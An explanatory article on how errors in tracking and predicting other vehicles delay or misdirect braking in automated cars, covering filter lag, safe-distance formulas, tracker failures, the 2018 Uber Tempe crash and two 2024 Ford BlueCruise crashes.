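# Rear-end collisions in automated driving: how errors in tracking and predicting other vehicles make cars brake late or wrongly

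## How does an automated car decide when to brake for the vehicle ahead?

To avoid a rear-end collision, an automated car must leave a gap and brake in time, as a human driver does, but it relies on sensors and software. The software estimates where the surrounding vehicles are and how fast they are moving, predicts where they will go over the next few seconds, and adjusts the car's speed accordingly. An error in any of these steps can make the car brake late or not at all and hit the vehicle ahead. It can also make the car brake hard when it doesn't need to, and the driver behind may not stop in time.

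Engineers call the automated car under discussion the ego vehicle. The lead vehicle is the one directly ahead in its path, and the following vehicle is the one directly behind.

### Who is driving

Automated cars range from those that need a watchful driver to those that need no driver at all. Regulators and carmakers generally use a scale from the engineering body SAE International, which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both. According to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the person in the driver's seat is still driving at Levels 0 to 2, even with feet off the pedals, and must supervise constantly. Level 3 features drive but can require the person to take over. Level 4 features drive under limited conditions, such as within one part of a city, and will not require anyone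 to take over, according to the full chart from SAE International (2022).

Partial automation is the usual name for Level 2, and "driverless" here means Level 4. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise is partial automation. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes it as a system that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for detecting hazards. Waymo's robotaxis are driverless. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) uses the label "L2++" for newer products such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can handle nearly a whole city trip but still leave the driver responsible. If a partially automated car brakes late, an attentive driver may still prevent a collision, but a driverless car has no driver to make up for the software's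 delay.

Two older functions can also slow a car for the vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows to keep a gap to the lead vehicle. On its own it is a Level 1 feature, and it also supplies the speed control in many Level 2 systems. Automatic emergency braking brakes hard by itself when it calculates that a collision is imminent. It does not count as driving automation because a momentary intervention leaves the driver's role unchanged, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018).

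The functions can be separate in practice. The NTSB noted that Ford drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was steering and holding speed. Driverless systems don't have this split, since SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes avoiding crashes in the driving system's job.

Automatic emergency braking is now standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, but its quality varies. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires it to work against a lead vehicle at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and to avoid all contact in track tests at up to 100 km/h. Carmakers were to comply by September 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to 2031 because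 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Crashes at high speed also do the most harm, so having emergency braking does little to justify late braking by the system that is driving.

### From sensor to brake

All of these functions need to estimate how far away the lead vehicle is and how quickly the gap is closing. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h, or 45 mph), 25 m behind a lead vehicle moving at the same speed, and the lead driver brakes hard.

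The car's sensors first detect a change in the distance or speed of the vehicle ahead. A camera is cheap and records fine detail, including lane markings and brake lights. But its image is flat, so software has to infer distance, and low sun or bad weather degrades the image. Some cars carry two cameras side by side and compute distance from the shift between the two images. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with radar and lidar. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo to get distance. The change in the echo's frequency also gives the closing speed in a single measurement. Lidar times pulses of laser light and builds a detailed three-dimensional picture, though most lidars need successive scans to work out speed.

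Designers combine sensors partly because their weaknesses differ too. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, note that radar copes with bad weather but can fail on irrelevant metal objects, while lidar can report ghosts when snow or fog reflects its light. They propose three independent subsystems that vote, so that the car treats a situation as dangerous only if at least two of them detect danger. If each subsystem misses a danger one time in 10,000, and their errors are independent, the vote misses it at most about three times in 100 million. The drawback is that the car doesn't treat a vehicle as a danger if only one subsystem detects it. Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar. Tesla relies on cameras alone, so it has to estimate closing speed from successive images.

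The next step is detection. *To New Beginnings*, a survey of this software by Stratil, Fent and colleagues (2025), describes a module that turns raw sensor data into labelled boxes, each giving an object's type, size and position. A single box has no history, so it cannot show that the car is slowing.

Tracking matches each new detection to an object detected earlier and keeps a running estimate, called a track, of that object's position, speed and heading. Many systems update the track with a Kalman filter, which extrapolates the last estimate to the present, compares it with the new detection, and moves it part of the way towards that detection. Moving only part of the way reduces noise, but when the lead vehicle brakes suddenly, the estimated speed falls more slowly than the real speed. Tracks can also have worse errors than this lag.

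Motion prediction uses the tracks and the road layout to forecast where each object will be over the next several seconds, often as several possible paths with probabilities. For the braking lead vehicle, one path might end in a full stop and another might include a brief slowdown before a turn. The planner receives these paths and the ego vehicle's position on the map. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides the planner's work into choosing a route, choosing a behaviour such as following or changing lanes, and computing a motion the car can physically carry out. The planner outputs a series of timed points for the car to pass through. A control layer converts those points into commands to the brakes, which need a moment to build up force.

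The car repeats the chain of tracking, prediction and planning many times a second. Mobileye's planner, for example, makes a new decision every 100 milliseconds and plans about ten seconds ahead. Each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in one affects the next. If the lead vehicle has begun to brake but the tracker still estimates a steady 20 m/s, the predicted speed will also be 20 m/s, and even a flawless planner will keep the ego vehicle at 20 m/s.

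Some companies have dropped the separate stages. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain, including thousands of lines of hand-written rules, with one neural network that learns from recorded driving and turns camera images into steering and braking. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that one motive for the change is that the connections between stages are fragile, because a detector can do well on detection scores that have little to do with what the planner needs. The same survey warns that the label "end-to-end" has become vague, since many such systems keep internal stages and merely train them together to produce the final driving behaviour.

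Stratil and colleagues point out that a fully end-to-end system is harder to validate because it has no explicit perception output to inspect. After a late stop, an investigator with a modular system can look for the stage that failed. With a single network, there may be no track of the vehicle ahead to examine, leaving only the car's behaviour to measure.

### How much delay a gap allows

The most useful measure of how an automated car brakes for the vehicle ahead is response delay, the time from when the lead vehicle becomes a hazard to when the automated car starts to brake. It includes the wait for the next sensor reading, the lag in tracking, any delay from predictions that change too slowly, the planner's cycle time and the delay in the brakes. When the hazard begins is partly a matter of judgement, and some regulations use a model of a careful driver to define it. If the lead vehicle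 brakes hard, the hazard can be taken to begin when that braking starts.

If the two cars in the earlier example, travelling at 20 m/s and 25 m apart, can both brake at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, each needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m to stop. Because their braking distances are equal, the gap shrinks overall by only the distance the ego vehicle travels between the lead vehicle's braking and its own. At 20 m/s, that is 20 m for every second of delay, so the ego vehicle must start braking within 25 / 20 = 1.25 s to avoid a collision.

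If the delay is 1.5 s instead, the ego vehicle travels 30 m before it brakes. The lead vehicle stops 25 + 33.3 = 58.3 m ahead of where the ego vehicle was when the lead vehicle began braking. That leaves the ego vehicle 28.3 m for a stop that takes 33.3 m, so it hits the stationary lead vehicle at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 28.3), or about 7.7 m/s (17 mph).

An extra quarter of a second of delay turns a stop with no room to spare into a collision at 17 mph. Impact speed rises fastest in the first few hundredths of a second past the limit. A delay of 1.3 s leaves the ego vehicle just one metre short, but it still hits at about 3.5 m/s, because it would have lost that speed in the final metre of braking. A common assumption for a human driver's reaction time is 1.5 s, which is why the familiar advice is to stay two seconds behind. When both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the longest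 delay that avoids a collision equals the time gap between them, whether a driver or a computer is braking.

Many braking functions use the time to collision, which is the gap to an object divided by the closing speed, rather than working with delay directly. A car 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 3 s. The measure is simple, but it assumes that both vehicles will hold their present speeds, which makes it badly misleading in the earlier example, where the lead vehicle brakes. When the lead vehicle starts to brake, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite. After 1.25 s, the last moment at which full braking still works, the gap is 20.3 m, the closing speed is 7.5 m/s, and the time to collision is still 2.7 s. A function that braked only once the time to collision fell to 2 s would start about 1.5 s after the lead vehicle did, and the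 car would crash much as described above. Using the lead vehicle's deceleration as well as its speed solves this, provided the track or the prediction includes that deceleration.

Errors in the track also affect time to collision, some more than others. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) treats this sensitivity as a derivative, the change in time to collision per unit of change in each input. In the example at 1.25 s, overestimating the gap by 1 m adds 0.13 s, while underestimating the closing speed by 1 m/s adds about 0.4 s. Accurate speed therefore matters most, but a camera or an ordinary lidar has to derive it from changes in position.

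The same delay is more dangerous when the gap is already closing. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) analysed adaptive cruise control when another car moves into the gap ahead. Every starting condition was safe without a sensing delay, but collisions appeared once a delay was added. Their probability rose linearly as the gap shrank and exponentially as the speed difference grew. Anticipating the manoeuvre by 0.6 s kept the probability low even for very aggressive cut-ins. The result comes from a model, but it agrees with the arithmetic, since a slower car that arrives suddenly leaves little time to correct a bad speed estimate.

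### A formula for the safe gap

The worked example runs from a given gap to the delay it allows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn the question round and ask what gap a car must keep if it has a given response time. Their answer is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for what a careful driver owes to others. It supposes that the lead vehicle brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect, while the ego vehicle first speeds up for the whole of its response time and only then brakes, and rather gently. The safe distance is

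d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the ego vehicle's speed, u the lead vehicle's speed, ρ the response time, a the hardest acceleration the ego vehicle might apply during that time, b the weakest braking it is sure to apply afterwards, and B the hardest braking to expect from the lead vehicle. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. With no acceleration, equal braking of 6 m/s² and a response time of 1.25 s, the formula returns the 25 m of the example. Less friendly assumptions lengthen it quickly. With a response time of 1 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and a lead vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance at 20 m/s is about 36 m, against 20 m under the simple assumptions.

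| Part of the calculation | Meaning | What a tracking error does to it |
|---|---|---|
| vρ + ½aρ² | Distance the ego vehicle covers before it brakes | Nothing directly, but a late track makes the real delay longer than ρ |
| (v + aρ)² / 2b | The ego vehicle's braking distance | Nothing; it depends on the car's own speed and brakes |
| u² / 2B | The lead vehicle's braking distance | A speed that is too high makes d too short; one that is too low makes d too long |
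| The measured gap, which the car compares with d | Room actually available | Too long a reading hides a danger; too short a reading can cause false braking |

Errors in the lead vehicle's speed matter most because the formula squares that speed. Suppose the lead vehicle has been braking for half a second and has slowed to 17 m/s, but its lagging track still puts it at 19 m/s. With B at 6 m/s², the calculated safe distance is 6 m too short. At 20 m/s the ego vehicle covers those 6 m in 0.3 s, which is longer than the margin between stopping and the 17 mph crash. At motorway speeds, the same 2 m/s error makes the safe distance even shorter than it should be.

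Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which respects this distance, and brakes as the rule prescribes whenever the gap falls below it, never hits the lead vehicle from behind, as long as the lead vehicle does not brake harder than B or reverse. The proof assumes the car knows the true speeds and distances. They argue less formally that reasonable measurement errors rarely matter, because a car that drives for comfort stays well above this distance. That is fair for a car that keeps a long gap, but it helps little in dense traffic, where a gap of 25 m at 20 m/s is ordinary and leaves no margin for error.

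The choice of B is also a compromise. A very large value covers the braking of almost any lead vehicle, but in the limit the formula treats every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. The paper proposes that regulators set such values.

In the first published version of the formula, the ego vehicle travelled for the entire response time at the highest speed it reached during that time, which made the safe distance too long by ½aρ². Braun (2018) described this error in *Minimum safe distance*, and the current version corrects it. According to *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, the model also fails to cover an ego vehicle that can brake harder than the lead vehicle. Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s when the lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², and the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 1 s. The formula gives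 a safe distance of zero because the ego vehicle needs less road to stop. But two seconds after the lead vehicle starts braking, while both cars are still moving, the ego vehicle has gained 4 m on it, so the cars would have collided if the initial gap had been 3 m.

Another approach builds the uncertainty into the distance itself. *VLM-CASE* (2026) keeps the formula, ties b to the road surface condition, and adds a margin that grows with speed and shrinks to zero as the view ahead becomes perfect. This helps in fog or heavy rain, when the system can detect that its view is poor, but it doesn't correct for a track that is wrong on a clear day.

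A safety margin in the distance ahead does not help if the car misjudges the other vehicle's sideways position. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane and there is no time to change lanes, the car must immediately brake at 3 m/s² or more. If it is on the roadside, the car does not need to brake hard. The two positions are five metres apart, so an error of about 3 per cent of the distance is enough to confuse them.

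## How does tracking go wrong, and how much braking time does it cost?

The braking calculations so far started from a wrong speed estimate. Such errors usually arise in tracking. A tracker can start too late, lose a vehicle, confuse it with another, or follow the right vehicle but get its speed wrong. Each fault uses up part of the second or so that an ordinary gap allows.

### One cycle of a tracker

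Weng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *3D Multi-Object Tracking*, built a deliberately simple tracker that other researchers still use as a baseline. It takes boxes from a lidar detector and repeats five steps for every new scan:

1. **Predict.** A Kalman filter moves each existing track forward to the time of the new scan, as if the object had kept its speed.
2. **Match.** The software measures how much each predicted box overlaps each new detection. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing, then picks the best set of pairs, and the software rejects pairs that barely overlap.
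3. **Update.** The filter corrects each matched track. The more uncertain the track is compared with the detection, the larger the correction.
4. **Start.** A detection that matches no track may be a new object. It becomes a track only if the software keeps matching it over the next three frames.
5. **Drop.** A track that matches no detection carries on by prediction for two more frames, after which the software deletes it.

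Recent trackers keep this cycle and mostly refine the matching, according to *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, a survey by Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026) that tested them on video of pedestrians and dancers, not on driving. The basic tracker in that survey matches detections to established tracks first, then matches the remaining detections to tracks that are not yet confirmed. This prevents short, noisy tracks from interfering with good ones. But when a new vehicle appears close to an established track, the tracker can assign the new vehicle's detection to the old track.

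### Late starts

At ten scans a second, waiting three frames takes 0.3 s, during which an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s covers 6 m. In the earlier example, an extra quarter of a second of delay was enough to cause a 17 mph collision.

Trackers wait before starting a track because detectors also report things that aren't there. Weng and colleagues tested different waits on cars in KITTI, a collection of recorded street drives. Starting a track after one frame instead of three reduced missed car positions from 788 to 693 but raised false ones from 365 to 797. Waiting five frames reduced false positions to 278 but raised missed ones to 988. A false track in the ego vehicle's lane can cause unnecessary braking, so a shorter wait means earlier braking for real vehicles but more unnecessary braking.

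A new track also needs an initial speed, which a single box doesn't provide. Weng and colleagues start every track at zero speed. Their tracker measures speed relative to the ego vehicle, so zero means that the new object is keeping pace with it. This is a good guess in flowing traffic but a very bad one for a stopped vehicle, because the track starts with a closing speed of zero when the ego vehicle is approaching at its full speed.

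Malvezzi, Pestarino and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a start in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing*. In controlled tests at the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi in 2025, their driverless race car approached a stationary car at nearly 60 m/s (about 130 mph). In the run they describe in detail, the software first detected the stationary car about 80 m away and set its initial speed estimate to the race car's own speed. The software began to use the track 150 ms later, after enough further detections had matched. By then the stationary car was 68.8 m away and its estimated speed was 6.64 m/s. At 350 ms after the first detection, the distance was 57.4 m, the estimate had fallen almost to zero, and the time to collision was one second.

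The wait therefore used up about 9 m. The remaining speed error made the time to collision look roughly 0.15 s longer than it was. Two design choices explain much of why both effects are small. Cameras, lidars and radars all feed the same track, so the required three to five detections arrive quickly. The software also marks the first speed estimate as very uncertain, so the next few detections change it a lot. A car on a public road often has fewer sensors, and it can't use a known racetrack to discard detections that lie outside it, as this software does. Many driver assistance systems also filter out stationary objects, which is a separate problem.

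### Missed detections

If the detector misses the lead vehicle for one frame, the track continues at its last speed. This does no harm while the lead vehicle holds that speed, but if it brakes during the gap, the track does not reflect the braking until the vehicle is detected again.

Longer detection gaps leave the car without a usable track for longer than the gaps themselves last. If the detector misses the lead vehicle for three frames in a row, a tracker with the settings of Weng and colleagues deletes the track at the third miss. It then treats the next detection as a new object, which must be confirmed before the car can use its track. As a result, the car has no usable track until 0.6 or 0.7 s after the last good detection, and it has lost its earlier estimate of the vehicle's speed.

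*SimpleTrack* (2021) measured how often tracking software loses objects that the detector has found. On Waymo's public driving data, the detector missed 21.5 per cent of labelled objects, and the tracking software lost a further 11.9 per cent that had been detected, partly because of its rules for starting and dropping tracks. Just over a third of the missed objects had therefore already been detected. These figures cover all labelled objects, not only lead vehicles, so they don't translate directly into late braking.

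### Swapped and merged vehicles

A tracker swaps identities when it attaches a detection to the wrong track. If the lead vehicle's track takes a detection from a vehicle 5 m further ahead, the lead vehicle appears to jump forward 5 m in a tenth of a second. A typical filter, such as the middle one in the table below, then raises the estimated speed by about 8 m/s. A lead vehicle that is braking hard may therefore appear to be pulling away, so the ego vehicle may not slow down.

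A stricter rule for matching predicted cars to detections can make tracking worse. When Weng and colleagues accepted almost any overlap between the two, their tracker made no identity switches on KITTI and missed 788 car positions. When they required an overlap of 25 per cent, it made 19 switches, missed 1,322 positions and broke more tracks.

Researchers also count an identity switch when the tracker gives a vehicle a new track number without confusing it with another vehicle. According to *Immortal Tracker* (2021), nearly all identity switches in three-dimensional tracking come from software that ends a track too early and later starts another for the same vehicle. The new track has no history, so a vehicle that has been braking for a second looks like one that has just appeared.

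Both kinds of switch damage motion prediction. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) added artificial swaps to the input of prediction models and found that accuracy fell markedly once more than 1 per cent of tracks contained one. A swap that lasted two time steps cut one model's performance by 35.5 per cent, and one that lasted to the end of the scene cut it by 59.1 per cent. A model that worked without tracks was unaffected. The swaps were random, whereas real ones happen mostly in crowded or partly hidden scenes, so the percentages are better evidence of how sensitive the models are to swaps than of how often swaps affect real cars.

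Merging is the opposite fault, in which two vehicles share one track. It can begin in the detector, which often produces several boxes for one object. The software keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it strongly, which can also delete the box of a real second vehicle. Tracking software has a similar rule. The race car's tracker, for instance, deletes the newer of two tracks that stay too close together.

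Sensor fusion can also merge vehicles. Malvezzi and colleagues estimate a car's distance by taking the lidar points that fall inside its box in the camera image and choosing the distance at which most of them lie. If a box contains both a motorcycle and the lorry ahead of it, this method would probably return the lorry's distance, because the lorry reflects far more points. The ego vehicle would then keep its gap to the lorry and brake too late for the motorcycle.

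### Tracks carried on through occlusion

When one vehicle hides another from the sensors, the tracker can keep predicting the hidden vehicle's position, but its designers must decide for how long. *Immortal Tracker* never drops the track of a hidden vehicle, and this change alone cut identity switches by 96 per cent. Weng and colleagues used a limit of two frames. Shortening it to one frame raised the number of missed car positions from 788 to 964, while extending it to three raised the number of false positions from 365 to 503.

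A carried-on track assumes that the hidden vehicle keeps a constant speed, so if the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² for one second, the track ends up 3 m too far ahead and 6 m/s too fast. The error is harmless if the vehicle stays hidden behind a lead vehicle that is also slowing, but it matters in a cut-out, when the lead vehicle changes lane and the hidden one becomes the new lead vehicle. If the returning detection matches the old track, the ego vehicle starts with an estimate of the new lead vehicle's speed that is much too high. If the detection is too far from the predicted position to match, the wait for a new track starts over. The ego vehicle can also brake for nothing if a hidden car has turned off the road but its track continues along the lane.

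Malvezzi and colleagues tested the tracking of a stopped car that had no track because another car had hidden it. The car in between braked at 7 m/s², the ego vehicle moved sideways to pass, and the stopped car came into view about 52 m ahead. The stopped car's estimated speed dropped to about zero within two updates. The result is weak evidence about a car that has to stop in its lane, because the ego vehicle had a clear view once it moved over and was planning to steer past.

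### Why the estimated speed lags

Even when every match is right, the lag from smoothing remains. Its size follows from the alpha-beta filter, which *State Estimation* (2026) describes as a constant-velocity Kalman filter whose correction factors engineers fix in advance instead of recomputing them at each step. Every T seconds it does the following:

- predicted position = old position + old speed × T
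- d = predicted position − measured position
- new position = predicted position − αd
- new speed = old speed − (β/T)d

The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1 in normal use. Larger values make the estimates follow each new measurement more closely.

Suppose the lead vehicle brakes at a constant rate a. Once the filter has settled, its estimated speed must fall as fast as the real speed, by aT at each update. Only the correction (β/T)d lowers the estimate, so (β/T)d = aT, and every prediction must overshoot by d = aT²/β.

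The overshoot has three parts. The last update left a position error of (1 − α)d. The speed error e, which is the quantity of interest, adds eT. The lead vehicle's braking during the interval adds ½aT², because the prediction ignores it. Hence

d = (1 − α)d + eT + ½aT²

and, with d = aT²/β,

e = aT(2α − β) / 2β

Dividing e by a gives the age of the estimate, which is how long ago the lead vehicle had the speed that the filter now gives. The table uses the common rule β = α²/(2 − α), with ten updates a second and a lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s². Its last column shows the random error in the speed estimate when each position reading has a random error of 0.5 m, calculated with a formula from *Topics in Mitigating Radar Bias* (2008).

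| α | β | Speed estimate too high by | Age of the estimate | Random error in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 3.1 m/s | 0.52 s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 1.5 m/s | 0.25 s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.6 m/s | 0.10 s | 3.1 m/s |

Half a second after the lead vehicle starts to brake, the error in its estimated speed is already 1.6 m/s with α = 0.5 and 2.4 m/s with α = 0.3. The 2 m/s error that shortened the safe distance by 6 m in the earlier calculation is therefore ordinary. If the planner starts braking once the lead vehicle's estimated speed has dropped by 2 m/s, the filter delays braking by about a quarter of a second with α = 0.5 and about half a second with α = 0.3. The half-second delay takes up 40 per cent of the 1.25 s available in the example.

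The same constants determine how quickly a new track corrects a wrong initial speed. With α = 0.5, an initial error of 20 m/s is still 8 m/s after three updates and 2 m/s after five. This is why the race car's tracker, like most full Kalman filters, makes larger corrections at the start of a track.

Less smoothing shortens the lag but makes the speed estimate noisier, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose the ego vehicle is again travelling at 20 m/s, 25 m behind a lead vehicle holding the same speed, and applies the safe-distance formula with a response time of 1 s and equal braking. The formula calls for braking whenever the estimated speed of the lead vehicle falls 1.6 m/s below the true one. If the errors follow a normal distribution, noise alone triggers this in about 31 per cent of updates with α = 0.8, in 6 per cent with α = 0.5, and almost never with α = 0.3. A car that acted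 on every such error would repeatedly brake for no reason, and the vehicle behind could hit it. Designers can make the planner wait until several updates agree, but that also delays braking when it is needed.

Blair (2023), in the lecture *Filter Design for Radar Tracking of Maneuvering Targets*, calls the constant-velocity filter the most widely used in tracking and gives a rule for tuning it based on the hardest expected manoeuvre, the update interval and the sensor noise. For braking at 6 m/s², ten updates a second and a position error of 0.5 m, the rule leads to an α between about 0.38 and 0.54. So even a filter tuned this way has a speed estimate that lags by 0.2 to 0.4 s while the lead vehicle brakes hard.

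Blair also warns that the filter understates its uncertainty during a manoeuvre, so a planner that widens its margin when the track is uncertain gets no signal to do so when it needs to. Using a filter that also estimates acceleration is not an easy fix, because its worst position errors were essentially the same in Blair's simulations.

Measurements on real vehicles show the same pattern. *aUToTrack* (2019) describes a tracker for a student self-driving competition and tests it on pedestrians whose true speed was known. It reports typical speed errors of 0.18 to 0.26 m/s when the pedestrians moved in a straight line and 0.59 m/s when they zigzagged, and attributes the difference to lag. The filter's tuning was a compromise between lag and smoothness.

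Radar's direct speed readings reduce these errors. Over a chase of about five minutes, Malvezzi and colleagues found a typical speed error of 0.77 m/s with all three kinds of sensor and 1.43 m/s without radar. Even with all three, the speed estimate lagged when a rival car braked abruptly during an overtaking manoeuvre, with an error that peaked at 5 m/s and took about 1.75 s to disappear.

These errors also last from one frame to the next, since each estimate starts from the previous one. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* that most prediction models train on hand-labelled histories without such errors. These models are therefore not trained to correct for a lagging track.

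### The Tempe crash of 2018

The best-documented case of a tracking fault that delayed braking is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road at night, away from any crosswalk. A human operator was on board to take over when the self-driving system failed.

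Uber's software tracked each object and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its class and earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it stopped using the earlier positions. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how often this happened.

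| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
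| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but for more than four seconds the software placed her outside the car's path. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new, stationary object with no history. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software also used the usual goal of that class, which for vehicles and bicycles in a lane is to travel along it. Neither method predicted that she would walk across the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because it was not designed to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

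With 1.2 s left before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber had defined as a need for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression, so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had added the pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the pause began.

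When the pause ended, 0.2 s before impact, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard merely to soften a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, took the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 s to build up to 7 m/s², so under these two limits a car at 44 mph needs about 42 m to stop. Uber's car therefore had to begin braking about 2.1 s before it reached the pedestrian. It first detected her 3.5 s before that point but recognized the danger 0.9 s after it. The one-second pause removed the chance of a slower impact, though it did not cause the failure to stop. If the brakes had delivered 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition, the car would have hit her at roughly 18 mph.

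The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

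After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the class changed. It also removed the pause, raised the limit on how fast braking could increase, to 20 m/s³, and allowed emergency braking to make a crash less severe. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. The new version classified the pedestrian correctly about 88 m away and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran the test itself, and the new version included other improvements, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the track history.

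## Why do some automated cars drive into stopped vehicles at highway speed?

Partially automated cars have driven into stopped cars, police cars and fire trucks without braking at all. Tracking lag explains little of this, because a car stopped in a motorway lane has a constant speed and should be easy to track. Many systems treat stationary objects differently from moving ones, and at high speed the software may not brake for a stopped vehicle even after the sensors have detected it.

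The most detailed evidence comes from two fatal crashes in 2024, which the NTSB investigated together and reported on in March 2026. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running the hands-free BlueCruise system hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

### Philadelphia: the last two seconds

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, one of the Fords was travelling at about 71 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around both cars. The Ford hit the Elantra, and the drivers of both stopped cars died.

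The BlueCruise computer stored five readings a second for the last two seconds. It combines radar and camera data but records only the lead vehicle among those it tracks. The table shows those readings alongside a calculation of what full braking from each moment would have achieved. The calculation assumes a steady 71 mph and uses the NTSB's braking figures of 0.2 s for the brakes to build up, followed by a deceleration of 1 g (9.8 m/s²).

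| Seconds before impact | Lead vehicle in the Ford's record | Result if full braking had begun then |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Moving, 71 m ahead, 4.7 m to the right | Stops about 6 m short |
| 1.8 | Moving, 71 m ahead, 5.1 m to the right | Hits at about 7 mph |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | Hits at about 26 mph, rising to 62 mph |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 m ahead, 0.5 m to the left | Hits at about 66 mph |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 m ahead, 0.8 m to the left | Hits at full speed |

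The moving vehicle in the first two readings was probably the Genesis. At 2.0 s the Ford was 209 ft (64 m) from the Elantra, and the vehicle it recorded was 233 ft (71 m) away and one lane to the right. The Genesis had therefore already passed the stopped cars, and the Elantra was the next vehicle in the Ford's lane.

For about the next second, the record shows no lead vehicle, although the Elantra was between 51 m and 19 m away. The Elantra is visible in a picture the forward camera took one second before impact, but the camera software reported no threat then or later. The stationary vehicle recorded at 0.4 s matches the Elantra's position, and the NTSB thinks radar alone probably detected it.

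Each reading also carries a confidence level from 0 to 5. Ford's automatic emergency braking requires level 5, and the level was 0 in every reading before the crash. It was also 0 for the moving Genesis, so it did not distinguish stopped vehicles from moving ones. Emergency braking was switched on but never activated. The car requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 s, and nobody knows whether it sounded.

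When the car was 209 ft (2.0 s) away from the Elantra, it had about 0.2 s to recognise it and command full braking in order to stop in time. At 71 mph the car covers 104 ft every second, so it travels 21 ft while the brakes build up. Stopping at 1 g then takes 104² / (2 × 32.2), or about 168 ft, for a total of 189 ft (58 m). That leaves 20 ft, which the car covers in about 0.2 s.

That estimate is generous, because 1 g is close to the hardest a car can brake on a dry road. At the 6 m/s² used in the earlier examples, the car would have had to start braking about 2.8 s before impact, before the recording began. Braking that started 1.6 s before impact would not have prevented the crash, but the car would have hit the Elantra at about 26 mph instead of 72.

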